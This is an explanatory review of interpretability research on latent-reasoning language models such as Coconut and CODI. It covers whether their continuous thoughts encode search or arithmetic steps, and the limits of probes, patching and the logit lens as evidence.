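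On both logic sets, the models almost always gave the same answer when their thoughts were removed. Removing a thought also removes a step of computation, so in a second test Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead replaced every thought with the average thought at that position. This kept the number of steps the same but erased whatever was specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, it fell by 25 to 31.5 points in three of the models and by 5.8 points in the Llama version of Coconut.

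Nearly all of Coconut's advantage over immediate answers on ProsQA came from what it learned in training, not from reasoning in its continuous thoughts. GPT-2 scored 98.0% when trained with Coconut, 76.0% when trained to answer immediately, and 74.2% when trained to reason in writing. But the model trained to answer immediately had never seen a worked solution, whereas Coconut starts its training on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models to answer in all three ways, with a marker to select the way. One such GPT-2 model scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without Coconut's thoughts. Across both logic sets, the scores for latent reasoning and immediate answers never differed by more than 0.4 points.

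The same comparison is harder to interpret for arithmetic. Thoughts raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 version of CODI from 27.8% to 33.7% but lowered that of the Llama version by 2.4 points. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), whose method Dilgren and Wiegreffe borrowed, had measured a gain of 4.9 points for the Llama version. Training a model to answer in three ways also changes it. The GPT-2 version of Coconut solved 33.1% of the arithmetic problems when trained on latent reasoning alone, but 22.1% when trained to answer in all three ways. I'd put more weight here on the test with averaged thoughts, since it leaves the original model intact.

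According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the category with the most probability in Coconut's first thought is the model's final answer. The answer is therefore mostly determined by the time of the thought that Hao and colleagues examined, and the other categories share the remaining probability. Some of Hao and colleagues' other evidence came from making Coconut continue in words after a few thoughts. A model may well need its thoughts to write the next step of a solution even if it doesn't need them to answer.

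PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. Every puzzle in it can be solved by moving from each category to the one with the most onward links, which is usually the one the text mentions most often. A model could do this counting while it reads the question.

None of this rules out search. A model could search while reading the prompt, or in thoughts it doesn't need. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), who found breadth-first search on ProsQA in models trained from scratch to reason in continuous thoughts, but not in models that had first learned ordinary language. So a small network can learn the search that Zhu and colleagues' theory describes, but Coconut models built from pretrained language models apparently don't.

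Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, looked for rival answers instead of rival paths. They asked Coconut and CODI models yes-or-no questions many times with random sampling, kept the questions on which the answer varied, and scored each thought by

$$SS(t) = \min\left(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\; p_{\text{no}}(t)\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability. It was low from the first thought onwards when measured through the model's usual answer format. A separate readout of the thoughts gave higher scores, which dropped only at the last thought. The thoughts can therefore still contain information about one answer after the model has begun to favour the other. But a model that is simply unsure would also have a high score, and Li and colleagues had selected the questions on which the model was unsure.

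### Intermediate results in CODI

Cywiński and colleagues studied the Llama version of CODI on problems with two intermediate results. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third of the six thoughts and 16 at the fifth. The other thoughts mostly decoded to unrelated tokens. The pattern held across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, and the two intermediate results had high probability even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer, 24, never appeared, as expected, since CODI's teacher leaves the last step out of its chain.

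They then tested whether the model uses these values by overwriting one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other problems. If those problems had the same intermediate values, accuracy didn't change, whichever thought they overwrote. If the values were different, accuracy fell only when they overwrote the third or fifth thought.

A further test checked whether replacing a thought would produce a specific new answer. Suppose the fifth thought in the team problem is replaced with an average from problems whose second result was 20. A model that takes its second result from the fifth thought should then answer 8 + 20 = 28. The models gave the predicted answer far more often than they did with no change or with a random vector in that position, but still not very often. This isn't surprising, since the question is still in the input and leads to the original answer.

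Cywiński and colleagues tested how much the thoughts could do without the question by averaging the prompt's hidden states over 50 versions of the same template, which blurred the numbers in the prompt. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Thoughts from other problems with the same two intermediate values worked just as well, while thoughts with different values didn't help. On these problems, the thoughts therefore seem to contain little useful information beyond those two values.

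### Storing or calculating?

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes CODI as alternating between storing numbers in even-numbered thoughts and performing operations on them in odd-numbered thoughts. Changing numerical features disrupted the model most at the storage steps. When the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the operation steps.

Whether this contradicts Cywiński and colleagues, who found stored values at the odd-numbered third and fifth thoughts, depends on where the counting starts.

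| Thought, counting from one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | | | first result | | second result | |
| *Scratchpad Thinking*, if it counts from zero | store | operate | store | operate | store | operate |
| *Scratchpad Thinking*, if it counts from one | operate | store | operate | store | operate | store |

If the count starts at zero, the two studies agree completely, because the thoughts that hold the values are also the ones whose loss hurts the model's performance most. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, a forum post that applies the logit lens to Cywiński and colleagues' model, also treats the two findings as consistent, but it interprets the third and fifth thoughts as calculation steps and the even-numbered ones as storage.

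neverix counts from one and comes to a similar view. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, results appear at odd-numbered thoughts, each of which attends to the numbers that go into the calculation. Even-numbered thoughts decode to seemingly random characters, but they attend most strongly to the thought before them, and later calculations attend to them in turn. On this view the odd thoughts calculate and the even ones store. That fits the attention patterns, but it doesn't fit the patching results, in which overwriting the second, fourth or sixth thought did no harm. Attention is also weaker evidence than patching, because it shows where a model looks and not what it takes from there. A count from zero is therefore more likely, at least for the Llama version. The GPT-2 version may differ.

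In both readings, results appear at every other thought, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples show the same pattern. In a problem about yogurts given to the GPT-2 version of CODI, the solution begins 2 × 30 = 60 and 60 ÷ 4 = 15, and the 60 appears at the first thought and the 15 at the third. They didn't find a clear alternation in the Llama version, or any in Coconut. The alternation may not come from CODI's training method, since *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in control models trained without it.

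### What happens on longer problems

Two intermediate results fit comfortably into six thoughts. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small three-layer CODI models on problems whose length they could control. Each problem is a list of numbers, which the model has to combine from left to right:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate state is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, so the answer is 89 mod 50 = 39.

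On these two-step problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate state an average probability of 36–71% at each of the six thoughts. The last input, 4 in the example, didn't appear in the thoughts. When it answered, the model read this input from the question and did the final calculation.

Liang and Pan used patching to test which thoughts mattered. They changed the second input, which corrupts the intermediate state, and then restored hidden states from the original run one position at a time. Restoring the state at the marker that opens latent mode could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring a later one did not help. However, when Liang and Pan let the answer position read from only one thought, any of the first four was enough for most of the accuracy, so the third and fourth thoughts evidently also hold usable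 copies of the intermediate state. Restoring one of them alone probably failed because the answer position could still read the corrupted copies in earlier thoughts.

With three steps, both intermediate states appeared in the thoughts. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate states appeared. Liang and Pan tested up to 31 steps, and the models never developed a longer chain.

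This can sometimes work because the calculation discards information about earlier states. If the next input is 10, a state of 3 leads to 31, and a state of 8 leads to 81, which is also 31 modulo 50. Multiplying by 10 merges the 50 possible states into five groups, so the next state depends only on which group the previous state was in. An input of 25 leaves two groups, and an input of 0 makes everything before it irrelevant. The last few inputs can therefore determine much of the answer.

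Replacing 50 with a prime number removes this help. With 53, a state of 3 still leads to 31, but a state of 8 now leads to 28, and no input except 0 merges two states. In these versions, accuracy fell, and the intermediate states became faint or disappeared from the thoughts. Liang and Pan saw the same change in a second task, in which they could set how many of the steps merged states. So when a readout finds no trace of a long problem's early steps, the model may have found a way to do without them or failed to carry them out, and the readout may not be at fault.

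### Decoding a whole solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked how often the thoughts contain an entire solution and not just a number or two. In one of their example problems, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The table shows the logit lens results for the GPT-2 version of Coconut, at its six thoughts and at the state after the last one.

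| State | Relevant numbers among the top tokens | Place in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3 and 10 | inputs to the first multiplication |
| Thought 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 |
| Thought 3 | none | |
| Thought 4 | 5 and 8 | inputs to the second multiplication |
| Thought 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| Thought 6 | 30 | the first result again |
| Final state | 70 | 30 + 40 |

Read downwards, the table is almost a written solution without the signs. (The models rarely showed plus or times signs in their thoughts.)

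To find such solutions automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the ten highest-scoring tokens at each state and search backwards from the final answer, here 70. They look in earlier states for the numbers that produce it, 30 and 40, and then for the numbers that produce those. The search succeeds if it finds every step with its inputs before its result. Many problems have several valid solutions, so they check each problem against a median of five solutions.

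For problems that the models answered correctly, the search found a complete solution 65–93% of the time, depending on the model, when numbers in the question counted as available. When they didn't, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut, and from 65–71% to 8–17% for the other three models, which show their results but seldom the numbers that go into them.

The allowance makes the test much easier, since for Carmen's problem the search only has to find 30 and 40 somewhere before the end. To check for chance matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same search with five random solutions from other problems of the same length, and found at least one of them only 2–8% of the time. So ten tokens per state are not enough to find just any solution. But solutions to other problems use different numbers, so this is a fairly weak comparison. A stronger one would use wrong solutions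 built from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15. If those turned up nearly as often as the correct one, the thoughts might contain many different products rather than one particular solution.

Some failures came from the search rather than the model. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to make 76 and then adds 46, while the model's thoughts suggest it added all three numbers at once. In another problem, the reference solution writes 30% as 30/100, while the model showed only a 30.

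The search also succeeds less often on longer solutions. Its success rate falls from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones in the GPT-2 version of Coconut, and from 85% to 20% in the GPT-2 version of CODI. Longer solutions give the search more chances to miss a step, but this explains only part of the drop. If the search found each step in CODI's thoughts independently, at the rate that gives 85% for two steps, it would succeed on about 67% of five-step solutions. Liang and Pan's models also lost their early steps on longer problems.

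### Checking a solution that nobody supplied

The backward search needs a list of valid solutions, and it doesn't show what a model did when it got the answer wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method works forwards and needs no solution. At each thought, it takes the highest-scoring whole number as the result of some step. It then lists every way to produce that number from the numbers in the question and from earlier thoughts. There are often several candidates, so the method changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the thought changes as it would if the candidate were correct.

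In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find how many were given out. The third thought in the Llama version of CODI decodes to 17. The model could have computed this as 22 − 5 or as 22 + 5 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 + 5 − 10 becomes | 22 − 5 becomes | Third thought shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 17 | 17 |
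| 22 → 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 → 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 → 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The first change can't distinguish between the candidates, but the other two support 22 − 5. The method identified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer in the same way, with three such tests for each step. A lenient rule that accepts a step after it passes one test would also have accepted 22 + 5 − 10 if the method had tried it first, so results under the stricter rules are more informative.

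For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method verified a full solution in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Across the models, most correct answers had a solution in which every step passed at least one test, and most wrong answers did not.

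Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model that gets a problem wrong has often skipped a step, and that skipping steps makes it more likely to miscalculate. The method also contributes to the gap. It only considers steps with correct arithmetic, so it would find no match for a thought that held 18 as the result of 22 − 5. It also assumes that the model solves the altered questions the same way and gets them right, which is less likely if it got the original problem wrong.

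A verified solution can still be wrong. In another of the paper's problems, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The GPT-2 version of Coconut correctly computed 5 × 8 = 40, but then added it to 100 instead of subtracting it and answered 140. The correct answer, 60, was also among the top tokens but ranked lower. Both of the model's steps are correct arithmetic, so the method could in principle verify them. The backward search likewise found a valid solution in 24–36% of the problems the model got wrong, typically alongside a wrong solution that the model represented more strongly.

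Changing the question shows that a thought depends on the right inputs, but not that the answer depends on the thought, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim otherwise. Cywiński and colleagues' patching provides some of the missing evidence for CODI, although on a narrower range of problems.

### How much the answer depends on each thought

Li and colleagues measured that dependence across more models, including a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They set one thought at a time to zero, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the answer usually changed in fewer than 10% of cases. On arithmetic, it changed in 10–20% of cases or more for several models, with thoughts in the middle of the sequence often changing the answer most often. Answers changed more often in Coconut than in CODI, and less often in larger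 models than in smaller ones.

A model never receives a vector of zeros in normal use, so some of these changes may come from the unfamiliar input instead of the lost information. Li and colleagues tried five other replacements on the Llama version of CODI, including average thoughts and added noise, and the same thoughts stood out as important.

They also traced how the effect of a missing thought spreads. They zeroed thought $t$, stopped the model at a later thought $s$, and compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer's tokens with those from an undisturbed run:

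$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\Vert\, p^{(s)}_{\text{thought } t \text{ zeroed}} \right) \right]$$

In models that reason in text, most of the influence ran from each step to the next. In latent models, much of it skipped over intermediate steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early thought to the last one.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that latent reasoning isn't a simple chain, but a scratchpad would also produce it. In the team problem, the final sum, 8 + 16, uses the 8 from the third thought and the 16 from the fifth. Written reasoning also needs the 8 again, but it can copy the number into the last line, right next to the answer.

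In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that a linear map can turn thoughts into close approximations of the hidden states at the ends of written steps. They conclude that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of those steps, but their interventions support a much weaker claim.

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Average change in the correct answer's log-probability |
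|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Swap in all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Swap in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Removing every thought left about 90% of answers unchanged. A change of −0.15 in log-probability means that the correct answer typically kept 86% of its original probability, whereas it kept about 1% with another problem's written reasoning. Thoughts from the wrong problem also did less damage than having no thoughts, which suggests that much of the thoughts' benefit to these models isn't specific to the question.

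Chang and colleagues interpret the swap as transferring a reasoning plan, because it moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. But if a swap with no real effect would move the model towards or away from that answer about equally often, 48.3% is about what we would expect by chance.

The researchers changed more answers by editing a single early thought. Moving it a small step in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1% of answers. This shows that the content of the thoughts affects the answer, but the model may not use that direction when its thoughts aren't edited. Edits based on their analyses raised accuracy on arithmetic and everyday-knowledge questions by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

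They also trained a small network to give each state a lower score than the one before it, and the scores fell at every step in 99% of sequences. They describe this as a steady descent towards the solution, but the network would do just as well if it had only learned to recognize each thought's position in the sequence, whatever the model was computing there.

These results seem to conflict with the 25-point loss that Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw when they averaged the thoughts of the Llama version of CODI. The two groups used different interventions, and Chang and colleagues' models were three to eight times as large. A larger model can do more of a grade-school problem while reading the question, and Li and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on any single thought. If model size explains the difference, continuous thoughts may matter less in larger models unless the problems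 also get harder.

### Why these thoughts can be read as words

These models are all small by current standards, and they all learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts decode into the numbers a written solution would contain.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a feature of the architecture could add to the effect. Many language models reuse the token embeddings in the output layer, so writing a token and reading it back amounts to replacing the hidden state with the nearest embedding. Feeding the state back directly has almost the same result if the state is already close to an embedding. A model that has learned to write "30" and then use it can therefore keep doing nearly the same thing in latent mode by producing a thought close to the embedding of "30". This explanation works less well for CODI, which passes each thought through a small network before feeding it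 back, so the model reads a different vector from the one researchers decode.

It is unclear whether the thoughts would stay readable in larger models. Between GPT-2 and the Llama model, which is about eight times as large, the share of answers with a verified solution changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 for Coconut. Size may not be the cause of Coconut's drop, because its GPT-2 version was trained with two thoughts per written step and its Llama version with one. The extra thought may have given the smaller model room for the inputs to a calculation as well as its result.

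Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect the logit lens to work less well on models with weaker ties to written language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. One way to test this, which none of these studies tried, is to train the same model on questions and answers alone, with no written solutions at any stage, and then run the backward search on its thoughts.

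## When does a pattern in hidden states explain a model's answer?

Many claims about what latent reasoning models compute rest on the same inference. Researchers decode a quantity from a hidden state, see that it matches a step in a known solution, and conclude that the model must reason through that step. For example, if they decode 12 from a hidden state while a model works on 3 × 4 + 5, it seems natural to infer that the model multiplied first and then added.

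The two premises aren't enough to support that conclusion. The 12 has to come from the state, not from the readout. If the claim is about latent reasoning, the 12 also has to result from that reasoning, not from something the model would do anyway. The answer has to depend on the 12, and specifically on its being the product, since a state can affect an answer for other reasons. Researchers have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

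### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn the task instead of reading the result from the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. One of their tasks was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising one for each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

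$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They tested several probes on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

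The three probes have similar scores in the first column, but the 1,000-unit probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The control also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the current word, which helps it memorise labels.

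Random labels aren't a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The paper traces this conflict to the assumption that hidden states contain no information about the random tags. Each tag depends on the word, and the states do contain information about the word, so a high control score can partly reflect the states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels given the states, which accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its errors.

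In latent reasoning, a probe is more likely to use position as a shortcut. A probe that predicts whether a model has finished multiplying could do well just by identifying the third thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in written reasoning. Its probes predict which hidden states will work when patched into another run, and states from early in the chain work more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so only position can help. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, so they used information other than position.

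*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result on parity, a task with a known structure that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy on the real labels, while probes trained on labels from other sequences stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

The logit lens has no weights to train, so it can't memorise labels. Researchers still need a comparison, because a number they can read in the hidden states may have nothing to do with the mechanism they credit for it.

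### The search pattern without feedback

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues made that comparison in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained Coconut and CODI models with six thoughts, along with a matched control that kept Coconut's format and its gradual removal of written steps. The control has the same extra positions, but each one receives a learned token, which is the same for every question, instead of the previous hidden state. These positions can still attend to the question, so their hidden states can contain useful information. If feeding hidden states back into the model produces Coconut's apparent search, the search pattern should be weaker in this control.

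A second comparison model keeps the feedback but changes the curriculum. Each training step has a 30% chance of using a stage other than the current one, so the shift from written steps to thoughts is less orderly.

On the ProsQA logic puzzles, the researchers interrupted each model after a few thoughts, made it continue with the word "Every", and compared the probabilities it gave the categories at the next depth. If the model is searching, the probability should start spread over several categories and then concentrate on those that lead to the target. The table shows how often the most probable category was a correct one in the GPT-2 models.

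| Thoughts so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65% | 63% | 85% | 93% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 65% | 72% | 89% | 97% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 91% | 89% | 87% | 71% |

The control shows the supposed search pattern at least as clearly as Coconut does, so a model doesn't need to feed its thoughts back to show it. The mixed-stage model does feed its thoughts back but shows the reverse pattern. All three models solve 95–98% of the puzzles, so a model doesn't need the pattern to solve them. The early spread also involved a negligible amount of probability. After one thought, the total for all the candidate categories rounded to zero in both Coconut and the control.

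When the researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.2-1B, the control again matched Coconut, but the mixed-stage model no longer showed the reverse pattern.

Both models may still search while they read the puzzle, but the pattern can't serve as evidence that fed-back thoughts carry out the search.

### Readable numbers and correct answers

Aswal and colleagues tested the scratchpad account in a similar way on the same models. They applied the logit lens to each thought and counted how often the lens showed an intermediate result from the reference solution. They also forced thoughts on ordinary GPT-2 and on a GPT-2 trained only to write out its reasoning, neither of which had trained with such thoughts.

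| GPT-2 model | Thoughts that show an intermediate result | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 62.1% | 26.4% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| Trained on written reasoning only | 28.2% | 41.9% (in writing) |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Among the trained models, the one with the most readable thoughts solved the fewest problems. The model trained on written reasoning even showed the same alternation as CODI. Its forced thoughts displayed an intermediate result 36–52% of the time at every other position and 7–12% at the positions in between.

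In the Llama versions, an ordinary model with forced thoughts showed intermediate results about as often as CODI (30.7% against 30.2%), but it solved 7.7% of the problems against CODI's 44.6%. The measure may be too easy to satisfy, because a number copied from the question counts if it happens to equal an intermediate result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for complete solutions is a stricter test.

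Another of their measures is too strict. It requires the first thought to match the first step, the second thought to match the second step, and so on. In every model, scores fall sharply after the first few thoughts, which Aswal and colleagues take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But CODI's results tend to appear at every other thought, so its second result would appear at the third thought and count as a miss even if the scratchpad worked perfectly.

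### Does the answer depend on the thoughts?

The researchers then removed all the thoughts when running the GPT-2 models.

| Model | Logic puzzles, with → without thoughts | Arithmetic, with → without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |

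As in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, Coconut's answers depend heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for the puzzles. The search pattern in its thoughts therefore explains its puzzle answers poorly. Each model was trained on only one task, so part of the contrast may come from the training rather than the kind of problem.

The mixed-stage model scored higher on arithmetic when its thoughts were removed, possibly because its training kept returning to stages with written steps, so it could still write out its reasoning. Its accuracy without thoughts was 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written reasoning. If so, the test compared reasoning in hidden thoughts with reasoning in writing, and the gain doesn't mean that the thoughts were useless or harmful. In the Llama version, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%.

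Removing tokens also removes the computation a model does at their positions. In the Llama version of the control, removing the learned tokens cut arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, although those tokens are the same for every question and so can't hold information about a particular one. The model lost either the chance to compute something at the extra positions or the format it had trained on.

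The opposite mistake is possible too. A model may normally use its thoughts but have another route to the answer, which takes over when they are gone. To find out whether thoughts have an effect while they are present, Aswal and colleagues used a form of activation patching known as causal tracing. They took two questions with different answers, ran the second while copying in hidden states from the first, and measured how far the output moved towards the first question's output:

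$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first question's normal predictions. If patching lowers it from 10 to 4, the recovery is 60%.

On the puzzles, copying the states of the whole prompt into the GPT-2 Coconut recovered about 90% of the output, while copying all the thoughts recovered less than 10%. On arithmetic, copying the thoughts recovered about 69%, and copying the prompt states recovered about 52%. This is good evidence that the content of the arithmetic thoughts matters, because they can determine the output even when the prompt implies a different answer.

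The Llama version of Coconut is harder to interpret. Removing its thoughts cut arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but copying them recovered only about 20% of the output. This conflict appears only when both tests are run. The thoughts may mainly provide extra computation, or they may work only with the question that produced them.

### Why Aswal and colleagues call influence graded

If removing a thought makes no visible difference, the thought might be unable to affect the answer, or its effect might be too small to notice. To tell these apart, the researchers looked for the directions in which changing a thought affects the answer most. For each question, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. They then kept the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of the gradients' total squared size. For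 Coconut, this took about 12 directions for the puzzles and 127 for arithmetic, out of the 768 dimensions in a GPT-2 thought.

With these directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, they could rescale just that part of a thought:

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\, B B^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes the part, and setting it to 10 makes it ten times as large. An equal number of random directions, treated the same way, served as a comparison.

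On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive part cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting a random part left it at 34.6%. The sensitive part, about a sixth of the dimensions, therefore accounts for most of what the thoughts contribute. On the puzzles, deleting the sensitive part changed nothing, but making it 100 times as large changed 34.4% of the answers, while doing the same to random directions changed 1.2%. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree. Even when a model doesn't need its thoughts for a task, they can still change its answer.

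This evidence is convincing for arithmetic, but for the puzzles it depends on extreme edits. Making the sensitive part five times as large changed no answers, and making it ten times as large changed 0.2% of them. At 100 times, the edit adds a vector about 2.6 times as long as the original thought. The random edits would typically be even longer, so the effect depends on direction and not just size, but such thoughts never occur in normal use. The result shows that the sensitive part can affect the answer, which is weaker than showing that the model normally uses it to reach the answer. For CODI, there is little evidence of even this effect on the puzzles, since the edits changed 1.2% of answers, compared with 0.9% for random directions.

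### Large patterns that hardly matter

Those 12 directions hold only about 2.6% of a thought's length, so methods that look for the largest patterns, such as principal component analysis and representational similarity analysis, could easily overlook them. Training makes this problem worse. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that networks tend to learn simple features first, and that the features they learn first take up more of their hidden states. Training a network on the harder feature first narrows the gap between it and the simpler one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) found similar effects for how common a feature is in the data and where it appears in a sequence.

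Suppose a network needs two features to answer, a simple one with a variance of 9 and a complex one with a variance of 1. The first principal component will capture 90% of the variance but miss the complex feature. A second network that computes only the simple feature would have a similar table of distances between states, so similarity analysis would make the two networks look nearly alike.

Aswal and colleagues' mixed-stage model is an extreme case. On the puzzles, 99.1% of the variance in its thoughts depended only on each thought's position in the sequence. The thoughts formed almost perfectly separate clusters, one for each position, when plotted on two principal components. But the model's answers hardly changed when the researchers removed this variation.

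How much the thoughts change from one to the next is also a poor guide to whether the model uses them. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the thoughts on puzzles hardly changed, and the model didn't need them. In the Llama version, the thoughts on arithmetic problems were almost as static, but removing them lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points.

### Several algorithms that pass the same test

Even when an intervention changes the answer exactly as predicted, more than one explanation may fit the result. For example, the XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms give the same outputs but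 have different intermediate steps.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every group of neurons as a possible location for each intermediate step of an algorithm. For each group, they replaced the neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would if those neurons computed that step. They tried two algorithms, and each passed perfectly in several locations. In a second approach, they first looked for parts of the network that computed XOR on their own, then interpreted the neurons in those parts. They found many such parts, each with several valid interpretations.

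XOR has only four possible inputs, so a neuron takes at most four values, and there are many ways to sort so few values into "yes" and "no". Richer tasks allow more interventions, which should rule out more candidate explanations, though nobody knows how many would remain in a language model. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. It might only need to predict what the network does or help people control it. That is reasonable if the remaining explanations agree about the cases people care about. If they disagree about a new kind of input, an experiment is needed to distinguish them.

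### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor chip in the Apple I. They chose three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

The researchers first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", even if the intervention correctly showed that Donkey Kong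 can't start without it.

Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. The switching rates of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, though Jonas and Kording knew that none of these transistors directly controlled brightness. When they reduced the chip's activity to six components, one followed the clock signal and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both signals, but neither explains how it carries out an instruction. A method for inferring how regions influence one another identified some connections correctly but missed others.

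The study divided neuroscientists. At a workshop where Jonas presented it, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that the comparison between brains and microprocessors was "provocative, but misleading". He sees no reason to expect methods for one to work on the other, because brains have backup circuits, vary from moment to moment and rewire themselves as they learn. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study put into words what most thoughtful people already believed.

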